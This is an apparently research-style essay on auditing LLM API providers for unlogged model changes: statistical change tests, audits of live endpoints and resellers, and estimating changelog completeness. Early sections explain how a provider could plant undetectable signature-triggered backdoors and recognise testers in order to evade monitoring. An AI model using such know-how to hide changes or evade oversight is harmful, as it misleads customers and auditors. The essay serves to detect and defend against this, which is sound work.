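A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that changes a model's behaviour on inputs containing a secret trigger. In the worst case, the trigger is so rare that no feasible number of prompts will hit it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that anyone who controls a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) can add a backdoor that outsiders can't find by querying it. Outsiders who query both the original and the altered version as often as their computing power allows still have only a negligible chance of finding an input on which the two differ.

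The theorem assumes that secure digital signatures exist. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but others can check. The backdoor responds only to inputs that carry a valid signature, so finding a trigger by experiment would amount to forging a signature. The theorem also assumes that the observer has limited computing power, doesn't have the secret key and hasn't obtained a triggering input from someone who has it. If a random input had one chance in 2¹²⁸ of carrying a valid signature, 3/*r* would be about 10³⁹ prompts.

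The theorem concerns classifiers, but the argument should carry over to language models because it doesn't depend on what the model does once the trigger appears. If so, no test based only on outputs can prove that a log is complete. A provider could add such a backdoor without logging it, and every change test and identity test would give the same result as before, apart from random variation.

Ordinary omissions may still be detectable. Quantization, a model update or a new system prompt changes the answers to many prompts, and the provider can't confine those effects to signed inputs. The theorem is also not evidence that any provider has added a backdoor. A backdoor of this kind wouldn't save a provider money on ordinary traffic, because it has no effect on requests without the trigger.

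Inspecting the weights may not solve the problem either. Goldwasser and colleagues give a second construction that stays hidden even from someone who can examine the whole model. Its proof covers only certain simple kinds of network trained on random features and relies on further cryptographic assumptions, so it doesn't show that the same is possible for large language models.

### Providers that treat testers differently

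The tests described so far assume that a provider handles a tester's requests like anyone else's. A dishonest provider could try to recognise tests and answer them using the configuration in its log. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* raises this risk for tests that use specially constructed queries. It sets three requirements for an audit: accuracy, a small number of queries and robustness to dishonest providers.

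If the provider recognises a fraction *d* of the tester's requests and answers them with the logged configuration, the share that reaches the changed model falls from *q* to *q*(1 − *d*). Suppose the provider has switched all its customers to a new model but recognises 90% of test requests. By the mixture calculation, the tester then needs about 100 times as many answers as if the provider recognised none. If the provider recognises every request, all the answers come from the logged configuration, and no sample size or statistic can reveal the change.

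Testers are harder to recognize when their prompts look ordinary. The rank test uses prompts from real conversations, so a provider that tries to give its testers special treatment will also have to give it to many customers. The cheapest monitors are easier to recognize because they send the same few strange, very short prompts every hour. They are still useful for finding mistakes, since a provider that doesn't know about a change has no reason to hide it. A tester could run them continuously and add an occasional test with natural prompts. If only the natural prompts showed a change, the provider might be giving the monitors special treatment, or the change might not affect the first token.

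The tester can also send each prompt only once, as the rank test does. Dilution to 20% would raise the number of different prompts that test needs from 100 to about 2,500. The MMD test can't do this because it needs repeated answers to each prompt. For a closed model, where the rank test is unavailable, the tester could collect single answers to fresh prompts before and after a possible change and compare general features such as length. That comparison would have less power because differences between the prompts would add noise.

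Spreading requests over many independent accounts protects against a provider that singles out one customer, but only if the provider can't tell that the accounts belong together. It also helps when a provider changes the model for some accounts before others, as in a staged rollout that the log should describe. If a change affects 16% of accounts, 18 randomly placed accounts have a 95% chance of including an affected one.

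Customers could also pool the answers they receive in normal use. A provider can't exclude these requests from an unlogged change without excluding the customers themselves. Anthropic says that about 30% of Claude Code users who made requests during the routing error had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. A random group of nine such users would have had a 96% chance of including someone affected. For an open-weight model, a tester who also knew each request's system prompt and settings could run the customers' prompts through a local copy and apply the rank test.

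Customers may not want to pool their private conversations, and those who do may not be typical. For example, customers who volunteer answers because they are unhappy with them would bias the sample towards bad ones. Rising user complaints led Anthropic to investigate, but the reports seemed contradictory because some users had trouble while others saw normal performance. Anthropic's privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine.

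None of these measures is guaranteed to work. The rank test outperforms MMD under random mixing, which shows that it resists dilution, but not how often a provider trying to recognise the test would succeed. A tester can't estimate that rate from the answers alone, because an honest provider and one that recognises every test would produce the same results. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* concludes that no software-based method yet works reliably and universally against a determined provider.

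Attested hardware, the trusted execution environments described earlier, avoids sampling. A customer who checked the processor's certificate for every request could detect a substitution even if it affected only one request in a million. The provider has to install the right hardware, publish enough about its software for outsiders to know which hash to expect, and offer certificates to all its customers. If it offered them only to testers, it could again treat testers differently from everyone else. A certificate can reveal a backdoor added after the provider's last log entry, because the hash would no longer match, but it can't rule out one that was already in the logged software or weights.

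## What audits of live services have found

Since 2024, researchers have run identity tests and change tests on about 300 commercial endpoints. They found dozens of apparent changes and many endpoints that differed from the advertised model. Providers have confirmed almost none of these findings, and only one detected change clearly matches an entry in a provider's changelog.

### Open-weight models compared with trusted copies

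In July and August 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints from nine providers, which served four Llama models that are now outdated. They used the MMD test on characters to compare each endpoint with Meta's published weights at 32-bit and 16-bit precision. They repeated each test on ten samples and failed an endpoint if at least half the repeats rejected both precisions. Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed.

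| Provider | Endpoints tested | Endpoints failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 4 | 3 |
| Groq | 4 | 2 |
| Replicate | 2 | 1 |
| Fireworks AI | 4 | 1 |
| Azure | 4 | 0 |
| Deepinfra | 4 | 0 |
| Together AI | 4 | 0 |
| Anyscale | 1 | 0 |

Each audit on one set of prompts cost at most $0.93. On the cheapest endpoint, three audits together cost less than $0.02.

Perplexity's endpoints failed on every set of prompts. The outputs of its Llama-3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did, and they varied less than those from Meta's weights. In three published continuations of a passage about a book, Perplexity's model gave the same publisher and year each time, while samples from the original weights differed. A temperature below the 1.0 that the researchers requested could have reduced the variation, but they didn't establish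 the cause.

The failures are unlikely to be due to chance. The highest false-alarm rate reported earlier for this rule was 10% per run, on coding prompts for Llama-3.1 8B. At that rate, ten independent runs would produce five or more rejections less than 0.2% of the time. A mistake in the reference copy is a more serious possibility. Serving software wraps each prompt in a chat template, which marks where the user's text begins and ends. The standard Llama-3.1 template also inserted the current date, but the token counts that the services returned fit the older Llama-3 template instead, so the researchers used that one.

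By October 2024, Together AI had switched to the template that includes the date. A tester could detect such a switch from token counts alone, without a statistical test. The date also complicates later change tests, because the model receives a slightly different prompt every day. The output for a border input could change at midnight even if the provider had changed nothing.

The audit probably missed some deviations. It tested the 8-billion-parameter models on Wikipedia, coding and general instruction prompts, and three of their six failures appeared only on the coding or instruction prompts. It tested the 70-billion-parameter models only on the Wikipedia prompts. One of them, Llama-3 70B on Amazon Bedrock, passed, although a separate estimate of distances between endpoints placed it among those that differed most from other providers' versions.

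Together AI's results also show that a pass can be weak evidence. The company disclosed that it used quantization, yet all four of its endpoints passed. The disclosure may not have covered those endpoints, but the test could also have missed the quantization, since it had only 9% power against a 4-bit Llama-3 8B on Wikipedia prompts under the same rule. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI. The researchers declare this interest in the paper and say they shared nothing with any provider before publication. This protected the audit from interference but meant that no provider had confirmed or disputed the results when they appeared.

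*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* reports a smaller audit of four endpoints. One was the Hugging Face endpoint with the missing leading space. For the other three, the table gives the share of trials in which each test found a difference from a local copy on an A6000 processor. The local A100 rows are a control.

| Model and source | Rank test | MMD test |
| --- | --- | --- |
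| Llama-3.2 3B, Nebius | 96.2% | 94.4% |
| Llama-3.2 3B, Novita | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Llama-3.2 3B, local A100 | 9.4% | 14.2% |
| Gemma-2 9B, Nebius | 31.2% | 43.2% |
| Gemma-2 9B, local A100 | 6.0% | 8.4% |

Both Llama endpoints differed from the local model by far more than a change of processor could explain, and the cause is unknown. The paper counts the Gemma endpoint as unchanged because both of its rates are below 50%, but they are about five times the rates for the A100. Nebius's Gemma therefore probably differed from the local copy too, though by less than its Llama did.

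### Resellers of closed models

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where they send requests. They found 17 of these services, used in 187 research papers. Individuals whose identities were unclear ran 15 of them, and four had closed by the time the researchers reported their results.

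The researchers tested eight models at each of three resellers, which they call A, E and H. They used LLMmap to identify the model behind each endpoint. They also used MMD tests to compare the endpoints with the official services, on two to four sets of prompts per model.

| Reseller | Endpoints where LLMmap named another model | MMD tests that found a difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 of 8 | 19 of 22 |
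| E | 2 of 8 | 7 of 22 |
| H | 4 of 8 | 14 of 22 |

Of 66 MMD tests, 40 produced rejections at a cut-off of 0.05, compared with about three expected by chance. Most of the rejections therefore probably reflect real differences, but the tests don't show what caused them.

LLMmap's closest match differed from the requested model at 11 of the 24 endpoints (46%). At reseller H, for example, GPT-4o-mini most resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. At resellers A and H, DeepSeek's reasoning model most resembled its non-reasoning one. Either substitution could plausibly save a reseller money. But in two other cases the closest match was more expensive than the model requested: GPT-4o for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 for GPT-5-mini. A reseller trying to cut costs would have no reason to make those swaps, so some of the 11 mismatches may be classification errors. Zhang and colleagues say that a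 match with another model supports a finding of substitution but doesn't prove it.

The tests also missed large differences. On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40 percentage points lower through reseller A than through Google, but LLMmap identified the right model and the MMD test found no difference on those problems. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google and about 37% through each of the three resellers, although LLMmap identified it correctly every time.

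The resellers may have used the right weights with a different configuration. Miao and colleagues point out that a relay can override the customer's settings, insert a hidden prompt or rewrite the returned text. The nearly identical scores at three resellers suggest a common cause, such as a shared upstream supplier, but Zhang and colleagues couldn't establish one.

The auditors built six endpoints to estimate error rates, three honest and three with a substituted model. LLMmap raised false alarms in 3% of decisions about honest endpoints and missed 5% of substitutions. The MMD test raised false alarms in 4.7% and missed 18.7%. These figures apply only to swaps of whole models, because the testbed didn't include quantization or hidden prompts. They may also be too low for live services. With a 3% false-alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one mismatch on average, but the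 audit found two mismatches that would make no commercial sense as substitutions.

Zhang and colleagues didn't contact the resellers, because doing so might have changed how the endpoints behaved. The audit therefore includes no response from the resellers.

### Hourly monitoring in 2025

The largest audit was in 2025, when Chauvin and colleagues used log probability tracking to check 189 endpoints for changes every hour for more than four months. They flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. In the table, an endpoint-year is one endpoint monitored for a year, or several for shorter periods that add up to a year.

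| Provider | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint-year | Endpoints | Endpoint-years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chutes | 11 | 0.8 | 71 | 13.0 |
| Fireworks AI | 9 | 2.2 | 14 | 4.1 |
| Nebius | 7 | 0.9 | 36 | 8.2 |
| Lambda | 6 | 1.9 | 18 | 3.2 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.3 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 1.0 | 4 | 1.1 |
| xAI | 1 | 0.4 | 14 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 19 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1.8 |
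| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 37 | 0.86 | 189 | 42.8 |

In June and July 2025, the researchers asked some of the providers about suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, but Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. This makes it more plausible that the seven alarms for Nebius reflected real changes, but it doesn't confirm any of them.

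The general guarantee for a threshold of 12 standard deviations would allow about 2,600 false alarms in 42.8 endpoint-years, so under the alarm rule alone, all 37 detected changes could be false. The recorded log probabilities make that unlikely. On Crusoe's DeepSeek R1 endpoint, for instance, a different token became the most likely one after the alarm. Two of the 37 changes appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model, which suggests a real shift in a shared system and means there were fewer than 37 separate events.

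Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. Chauvin and colleagues find this notable because users might expect those models to be more stable, but most of the monitored endpoints served open-weight models. Assuming that only Azure, OpenAI and xAI served closed models, which is consistent with the count of 34, there were about 1.1 changes per endpoint-year for open-weight models and 0.27 for closed ones. The rate for closed models is based on only three changes, so the true ratio could be far from four to one.

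OpenAI's result is harder to attribute to chance. The other nine providers averaged about one change per endpoint-year, and at that rate OpenAI's 19 endpoints would have had about seven. If changes occurred independently, the chance of seeing none would be about 0.1%. OpenAI's endpoints therefore probably had fewer large changes than the others, though the rule would have missed any that moved the average log probabilities by less than 1.0. Azure's GPT-4o endpoint had a suspected change, so the result doesn't extend to OpenAI's models on other companies' services. DeepSeek's result is very weak evidence because it covers one endpoint for about five weeks.

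### Daily monitoring in 2026

In early 2026, Chauvin and colleagues used border input tracking to test 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found persistent changes on eight. They counted a change only if they had four days of answers on each side of it, so only changes in roughly the middle 15 days could qualify. That is about 2.2 endpoint-years of effective monitoring, or roughly 3.7 changes per endpoint-year, compared with 0.86 in the 2025 audit. The newer monitor may have detected smaller changes or raised more false alarms, or its endpoints may have been less stable. The two audits don't show which of these explains the difference.

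One of the eight changes has direct outside support. Together AI's changelog says that on 29 January the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, which has about twice as many parameters. The monitor flagged this endpoint. This is probably not a coincidence, because if the eight alarms had fallen on random endpoints and days, there would be only about a 3% chance of one hitting this endpoint within a day of the changelog entry.

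Two more changes have weaker support. The monitor flagged DeepSeek-V3-0324 on Hyperbolic and on Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected the same model to DeepSeek-V3.1 on 23 January, and Chauvin and colleagues suggest that the other two companies may have made a similar swap, but Together AI's changelog can't confirm this. The remaining five changes are unexplained.

### Using a changelog to test the monitors

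All these audits lack a reliable record of what happened on the services. Researchers need periods when they know nothing changed to measure a monitor's false-alarm rate, and a list of actual changes to measure the share it misses. Usually only the provider has this information, and even the provider may not know about accidental changes, so nobody knows either rate for live services. Experiments with altered copies of models can't determine these rates, because they don't reproduce the mix of changes, traffic and hardware on a commercial service.

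A provider's public changelog is the best available record to check a monitor against, because its entries are dated and the provider writes them without knowing what the monitor found. Researchers can estimate the monitor's power on announced changes by counting how many of all the changes listed for the monitoring period triggered an alarm. This estimate will probably be too high for changes in general, because providers are more likely to announce large changes than small ones. Replacing one model with another, as in the Together AI case, is among the easiest changes to detect.

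A changelog is much less useful for measuring false alarms. An alarm with no matching entry may be false, or the changelog may be incomplete. Researchers who counted every unmatched alarm as false would be assuming that the changelog was complete, which is what the monitor is supposed to check.

One match also says very little about power. If a monitor detects all *n* of the announced changes, the lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for its power is

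$$0.05^{1/n}$$

If a test detects every known change it is tried on, the 95% lower confidence bound on its detection rate is 5% for one change, 74% for ten and 95% for 59. Researchers would therefore need dozens of dated log entries, preferably including small changes such as a new system prompt or a move to lower numerical precision.

A cooperative provider could produce better evidence in a few months. It could keep some endpoints fixed, change others on dates kept secret from the testers, and publish the full schedule afterwards. The testers could then measure how often the monitor raised false alarms on the fixed endpoints and how often it missed each kind of change on the others.

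## Setting alarms against the log

A change test can show that a service's answers have changed, but not whether the provider recorded the change. To find out, a tester has to compare the dates of the test's alarms with those in the log. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, come closest to proposing this. They want providers to update their documentation whenever answers to a large set of prompts drift past a threshold, and to log, within a fixed period, every change to components such as system prompts, filters and routing. They also define a "coverage gap", the proportion of deployed versions with no changelog entry, but leave measuring it to future work because it would require continuous monitoring. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes provider-side software that collects fine-tuning, deployment and monitoring events in a tamper-evident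 ledger.

No published work appears to use outsiders' alarms to estimate how many changes a log omits. The matching rules and estimates that follow are therefore a proposal, adapted from audits of other kinds of register and apparently untested on an AI service.

### The four outcomes

For any period, the log either has an entry or doesn't, and the test either raises an alarm or doesn't.

| Log and test | What it suggests | Other explanations |
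| --- | --- | --- |
| Entry, alarm | The logged change affected the answers | The alarm is false, or an unlogged change happened at about the same time |
| Entry, no alarm | The change was too small for the test | The change hasn't reached the tester, or never took place |
| No entry, alarm | The provider omitted a change | The alarm is false, or only traffic or hardware varied |
| No entry, no alarm | Nothing changed | The provider omitted a change that the test missed |

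A logged change that triggers no alarm is mostly evidence about the test's power, but it can also cast doubt on the log. Tests detect swaps between unrelated models almost every time. If a provider logs such a swap and the answers stay the same, either the entry is wrong or the tester is still getting the old model.

If a tester gets many more unmatched alarms than the false-alarm rate can explain, the log is almost certainly incomplete. A year with no unmatched alarms is much weaker evidence that the log is complete. If the test detects 60% of changes, three omissions would all escape detection with probability 0.4³, or about 6%. The tester therefore can't rule out three omissions at the 95% level, though they can rule out four. This limit applies only to changes that the test detects 60% of the time. If the test has no power against some kind of change, such as a well-hidden backdoor, any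 number of those changes could have happened.

### Matching by time

An alarm comes some time after the change that caused it, and the provider may also take time to write the entry. Let *D* be the longest plausible detection delay and *G* the time the provider has to log a change. An alarm at time *a* matches an entry if the entry's stated date of effect, *e*, satisfies

$$a - D \le e \le a$$

and the provider added the entry to the log by *e* + *G*. Suppose *D* is two days, *G* is three days, and an alarm comes at noon on 10 June. The change happened between noon on 8 June and noon on 10 June, so an honest provider might not log it until noon on 13 June. The tester has to wait until then before calling the alarm unmatched.

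The right value of *D* depends on the test. The live rule for log probabilities can respond up to a day after a sudden change. The border-input rule takes four days to confirm a change, but it also shows the day the answers first shifted, and the tester should match on that day. Small changes can take longer to detect. Leshin and colleagues detected a small temperature change after 18 hourly checks, which would have taken three days with a check every four hours, closer to how they run their monitor on live services. If *D* is too short, slow detections will look like omissions, but a longer *D* will match more alarms to unrelated entries.

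Kasmi, Saint-Drenan and colleagues had to align dates in the same way when they checked French records of rooftop solar panels against aerial photographs (*Nationally Consistent, Locally Incomplete*, 2026). A panel connected after the photograph was taken can't show whether the earlier record has gaps, so they counted connections in each municipality only up to the day of its photograph.

A provider could also hear of an alarm and then add a log entry with an earlier effective date. The tester can guard against this by saving the log's root when the alarm goes off and keeping the alarm private until the logging deadline has passed. Publishing a hash of the alarm record immediately lets the tester prove later that the record existed when the hash was published.

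The tester should match each log entry to only one alarm. Otherwise, they could attribute several changes in the same week to a single logged update. With a frozen baseline, the tester should also count an unbroken run of alarms as one event and then take a new baseline. The tester will still miss an unlogged change made at the same moment as a logged one, because the two changes produce a single alarm, which the tester matches to the entry.

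### Logs with too many entries

With a two-day window and an entry every 30 days, about 7% of false alarms will match an entry by chance. The share rises to 20% with an entry every ten days, and with daily entries every alarm will match one. A provider could therefore make its log look complete by adding a vague entry every day, such as "performance improvements".

In each log entry, the provider should record whether it expects outputs to change and, if so, on which kinds of prompt. If an alarm follows an entry where the provider expected no change, the tester should treat the alarm as unmatched, because the provider has either misjudged the effect or made another change.

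A provider might respond by predicting a change in every entry, but the tester could notice this by counting alarms. With 365 such entries in a year and a test that detects 60% of ordinary changes, the tester would expect about 219 alarms. If there were only 40, most of the entries probably had little or no effect on the model's answers.

Unstable endpoints cause the opposite problem. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues found that nearly every check of one Kimi K2 model on the provider DeepInfra raised an alarm, while checks of the endpoint run by the model's developer, Moonshot, raised none. On an endpoint like DeepInfra's, almost any log entry would coincide with an alarm, so the test would appear to have very high power. To measure how many matches between alarms and log entries are due to chance, the tester can shift every entry's date by, for example, two weeks and count the matches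 again.

Today's changelogs are rarely detailed enough for this kind of matching. Abraham and Bucknall found that eight of nine model developers published release notes, but these mostly covered new models and prices. At most four of the developers documented changes in the behaviour of existing versions. An alarm may therefore have no match in the changelog only because the developer never promised to list that kind of change.

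### Estimating how much is missing

A tester can use logged changes to estimate how often the test detects a change, then use that rate to estimate how complete the log is. In an example with invented figures, a tester monitors 12 endpoints for a year, with cut-offs that allow an average of one false alarm per endpoint. The logs contain 80 changes that should have affected the answers, and 48 of them have a matching alarm. Another 30 alarms have no matching log entry.

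The test's estimated power is 48/80, or 0.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.49 to 0.70. Of the 30 unmatched alarms, about 12 should be false, which leaves 18 real ones. If the test detects 60% of omitted changes as well, the number of omissions is about

$$\frac{30 - 12}{0.6} = 30$$

The providers then made about 110 changes and logged 80 of them, so completeness is about 73%. (That 30 alarms lead to 30 omissions is a coincidence.)

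Uncertainty in the test's power alone gives a range of 26 to 37 omissions. The full uncertainty is larger because the number of false alarms will vary around 12, typically by three or four, and the number of omissions the test detects will vary too. If the errors are independent and the false-alarm rate is right, a rough 95% range is 15 to 45 omissions, which would make the log between 64% and 84% complete.

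The tester can be much more confident that the log omits changes than about how many it omits. If 12 false alarms are expected, the chance of getting 30 or more is about one in 100,000. This calculation doesn't use the test's power, but it depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the true average were two false alarms per endpoint, 24 of the unmatched alarms would be false, and the estimate would drop to 10 omissions and a completeness of 89%. The tester therefore has to measure the false-alarm rate separately, on endpoints known to be unchanged.

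Estimates of this kind have a long history under the name capture–recapture, which *Performance of capture-recapture population size estimators under covariate information* (2023) describes as estimating the size of a population when some of its members go unobserved. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) discusses a version with two inspectors. It requires the number of defects that only the first inspector found, the number that only the second found, and the number that both found. Here the log and the monitor play the inspectors' parts. There are 32 changes only in the log, 18 found only by the monitor, and 48 in both. If detection doesn't depend on whether a change was logged, the total number of changes is

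$$\frac{80 \times 66}{48} = 110$$

where 66 is the number of real changes that the monitor detected. Completeness can be read off more directly as 48/66, the share of those 66 changes that had entries.

Ordinary capture–recapture has no place for false alarms. The audit by Kasmi and colleagues does, because their image-recognition software both missed solar panels and reported some that weren't there. If *C* is the capacity that the software found, *P* the share of detections that were correct and *R* the share of real panels that it detected, their corrected estimate is

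$$C_{\text{adjusted}} = \frac{P}{R} \times C$$

In the invented example, *P* is 18/30 and *R* is 0.6, so the formula also gives 30 omissions. Kasmi and colleagues could measure *P* by looking at a sample of the photographs, but a tester cannot check alarms this way and so must get the false-alarm rate from another source.

In their results, the image model found 84% of panels by itself, but the whole procedure found only 61% after later processing steps discarded some detections. A tester should likewise measure the power of the complete monitor, including its alarm rule and time windows, and not rely on a benchmark score for the underlying test. Overall figures can also hide local gaps. The corrected national total came within 3.3% of the grid operator's records, but in one department those records held only 39% of the estimated capacity. Similarly, a log that is 73% complete across 12 endpoints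 could be nearly empty for one of them.

### If omitted changes are smaller

The estimate assumes that the test detects omitted changes as often as logged ones. Logged changes are probably larger on average, so the test may detect omitted ones less often. If so, the 18 real unmatched alarms reflect more omissions than the tester estimated, and the log is less complete.

| Power on omitted changes | Estimated omissions | Completeness |
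| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 20 | 80% |
| 0.6 | 30 | 73% |
| 0.3 | 60 | 57% |
| 0.1 | 180 | 31% |

The 73% figure could also be too low. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached the version of Grok on the social network X. xAI, which develops Grok, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Unauthorized changes are unlikely to be logged, and some may be large. But small omissions are probably more common, because users and staff are likely to notice large ones, so it is safer to treat 73% as optimistic.

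The tester can check whether omitted changes are smaller than logged ones by comparing the distances of unmatched and matched alarms. If the unmatched alarms have smaller distances, the omitted changes are probably smaller, and more of them will have gone undetected. False alarms blur this comparison because they also tend to fall just above the cut-off. If the test detects 90% of logged model swaps but 30% of logged prompt changes, the tester should also estimate each kind separately wherever a follow-up test can show which kind an unmatched alarm belongs to. Kasmi and colleagues made a similar check by weighting each solar installation by its capacity. The software's detection rate was 64.9% with weighting and 64.5% without, so size made almost no difference within the range they studied.

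It is better to measure the monitor's power on changes that didn't come from the log. Kasmi and colleagues took their sample of known panels from volunteer-made maps and their own inspection of images, not from the records under audit. A tester could run a second, different test on the same endpoints. If that test finds 20 unlogged changes, confirmed by follow-up, and the first monitor had caught eight of them, then the first monitor's power on omitted changes is about 0.4. That raises the estimate to 45 omissions and lowers estimated completeness to 64%. The 64% is probably still too high, because both tests will tend to miss the same small changes.

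No such correction accounts for changes that neither test can detect. The estimate is therefore the share of detectable changes that the log records, and the share for all changes could be much lower.

### Staged rollouts

Providers often introduce a new configuration gradually, sending it a small share of requests at first. Suppose a provider logs that an endpoint is moving from configuration *A* to configuration *B* over ten days. On the fifth day, half the requests may go to each. Testing against each configuration separately could then raise an alarm even though the provider logged everything, as it could on an endpoint that mixes 16-bit and 32-bit machines.

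The null hypothesis therefore has to include every mixture that the log permits. If *w* is the share of requests that go to *B*, the endpoint's distribution of answers *Q* should satisfy

$$Q = (1-w)P_A + wP_B \quad \text{for some } w \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

Two prompts can show how a test of this hypothesis works. Suppose *A* answers yes to the first prompt 70% of the time and to the second 20% of the time, while *B* does so 40% and 80% of the time. Halfway through the rollout, the tester should see yes rates of 55% and 50%. If the rates are 55% and 20% instead, no single value of *w* fits both, because the first rate implies an even mixture and the second implies none of *B*. The endpoint is then probably serving something that isn't in the log. The tester couldn't have detected this with only the first prompt, because any yes rate from 40% to 70% fits some mixture. A test of mixtures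 therefore needs many prompts. It also works only if the provider chooses a configuration without regard to the prompt.

The tester can try a range of shares, such as 0% to 100% in steps of 5%. For each share, they build a reference sample by drawing each answer from *B*'s stored answers with that probability and otherwise from *A*'s, then run an ordinary permutation test. They report a deviation only if the test rejects every share. If the true share is one of those tried, the false-alarm rate stays at or below the chosen level.

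The test loses power because an unlogged configuration may resemble some mixture of *A* and *B*. A provider could exploit this by logging a rollout that never ends. Entries should therefore include start and end dates and, ideally, the share of traffic at each stage. If the log shows that exactly half the requests went to *B* on 5 June, the tester needs only one test for that day, against an even mixture.

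For a closed model, the tester usually has no sample of *B* until the rollout has finished. They can save answers from the rollout and test them afterwards, using the finished configuration as the reference for *B*. Until then, an alarm counts as provisionally matched if it occurs after the rollout starts and no later than the detection delay after it ends. If the provider assigns whole accounts to one configuration, each account's answers should match either *A* or *B*, and the tester should compare each account with both before pooling any answers.

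### After an unmatched alarm

In the invented example, only about 60% of the unmatched alarms are real. Before accusing a provider of an omission, the tester should repeat the test with fresh samples. Suppose the repeat has a false-alarm rate of 5% and uses more answers, so that its power is 0.9 on the changes behind these alarms. About 16 of the 18 real alarms will recur, but probably no more than one of the 12 false ones, so about 96% of the remaining alarms will be real. The tester should set aside part of the original reference sample for the repeat, since reusing an unrepresentative sample could produce the same false alarm again. A repeat can also miss a real change that the provider has already reversed.

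A second tester, with a separate account, connection and reference sample, can rule out faults in the first tester's software. If the second tester finds nothing, the alarm may still be real, because the change may have reached only some accounts.

The next step after an alarm is a longer test. Chauvin and colleagues see their log probability monitor as a cheap first stage, with more thorough investigations following its alarms. On an open-weight model, the tester can use the rank test to compare the endpoint with a local copy of the last logged configuration. On a closed model, the tester can run the maximum mean discrepancy test, but only if they saved long answers before the change, so collecting such a sample after every logged update is worthwhile.

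The tester should then ask the provider what changed on the endpoint between two given times and which log entry covers it. Some providers answer. When Leshin and colleagues flagged a change on an endpoint run by Parasail in December 2025, the company confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. The test had detected a real change, but the change could count as an omission only if the log had to cover hardware. A refusal to comment, like those Chauvin and colleagues received from two providers, does not change the evidence. Neither does a bare denial, since a provider may not know about its own mistake.

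If the question remains open, the tester can publish the prompts, the raw answers and the analysis so that others can repeat the work. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) describes suitable record-keeping software, which writes every request and raw response to an append-only file, with hashes, times and whatever information the provider returned about the request. When a run ends, it records a hash of every file, so a check will detect any later alteration. The published record should include the tests that found nothing and the cut-off chosen in advance. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the tester picked one alarm out of thousands of tests.

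These hashes show that the tester didn't alter the files afterwards, but not that the answers came from the service. *AEX* (2026) proposes that providers attach to each response a verifiable statement tying it to the customer's request. Only if the provider had adopted this scheme could a tester use saved statements to prove where the published answers came from. Publishing also lets the provider recognise the prompts, so the tester should switch to new ones before publishing.

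Testers may also face legal obstacles. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine developers restrict benchmarking, either explicitly or through broader clauses about competing products that could be read to cover it. Together AI, which hosts other companies' models, also forbids competitive analysis and benchmarking. A tester who publishes an alarm could therefore lose access to the service they are monitoring. Abraham and Bucknall recommend a legal safe harbour for good-faith testing in the public interest. It could require testers to disclose their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider within a set time.
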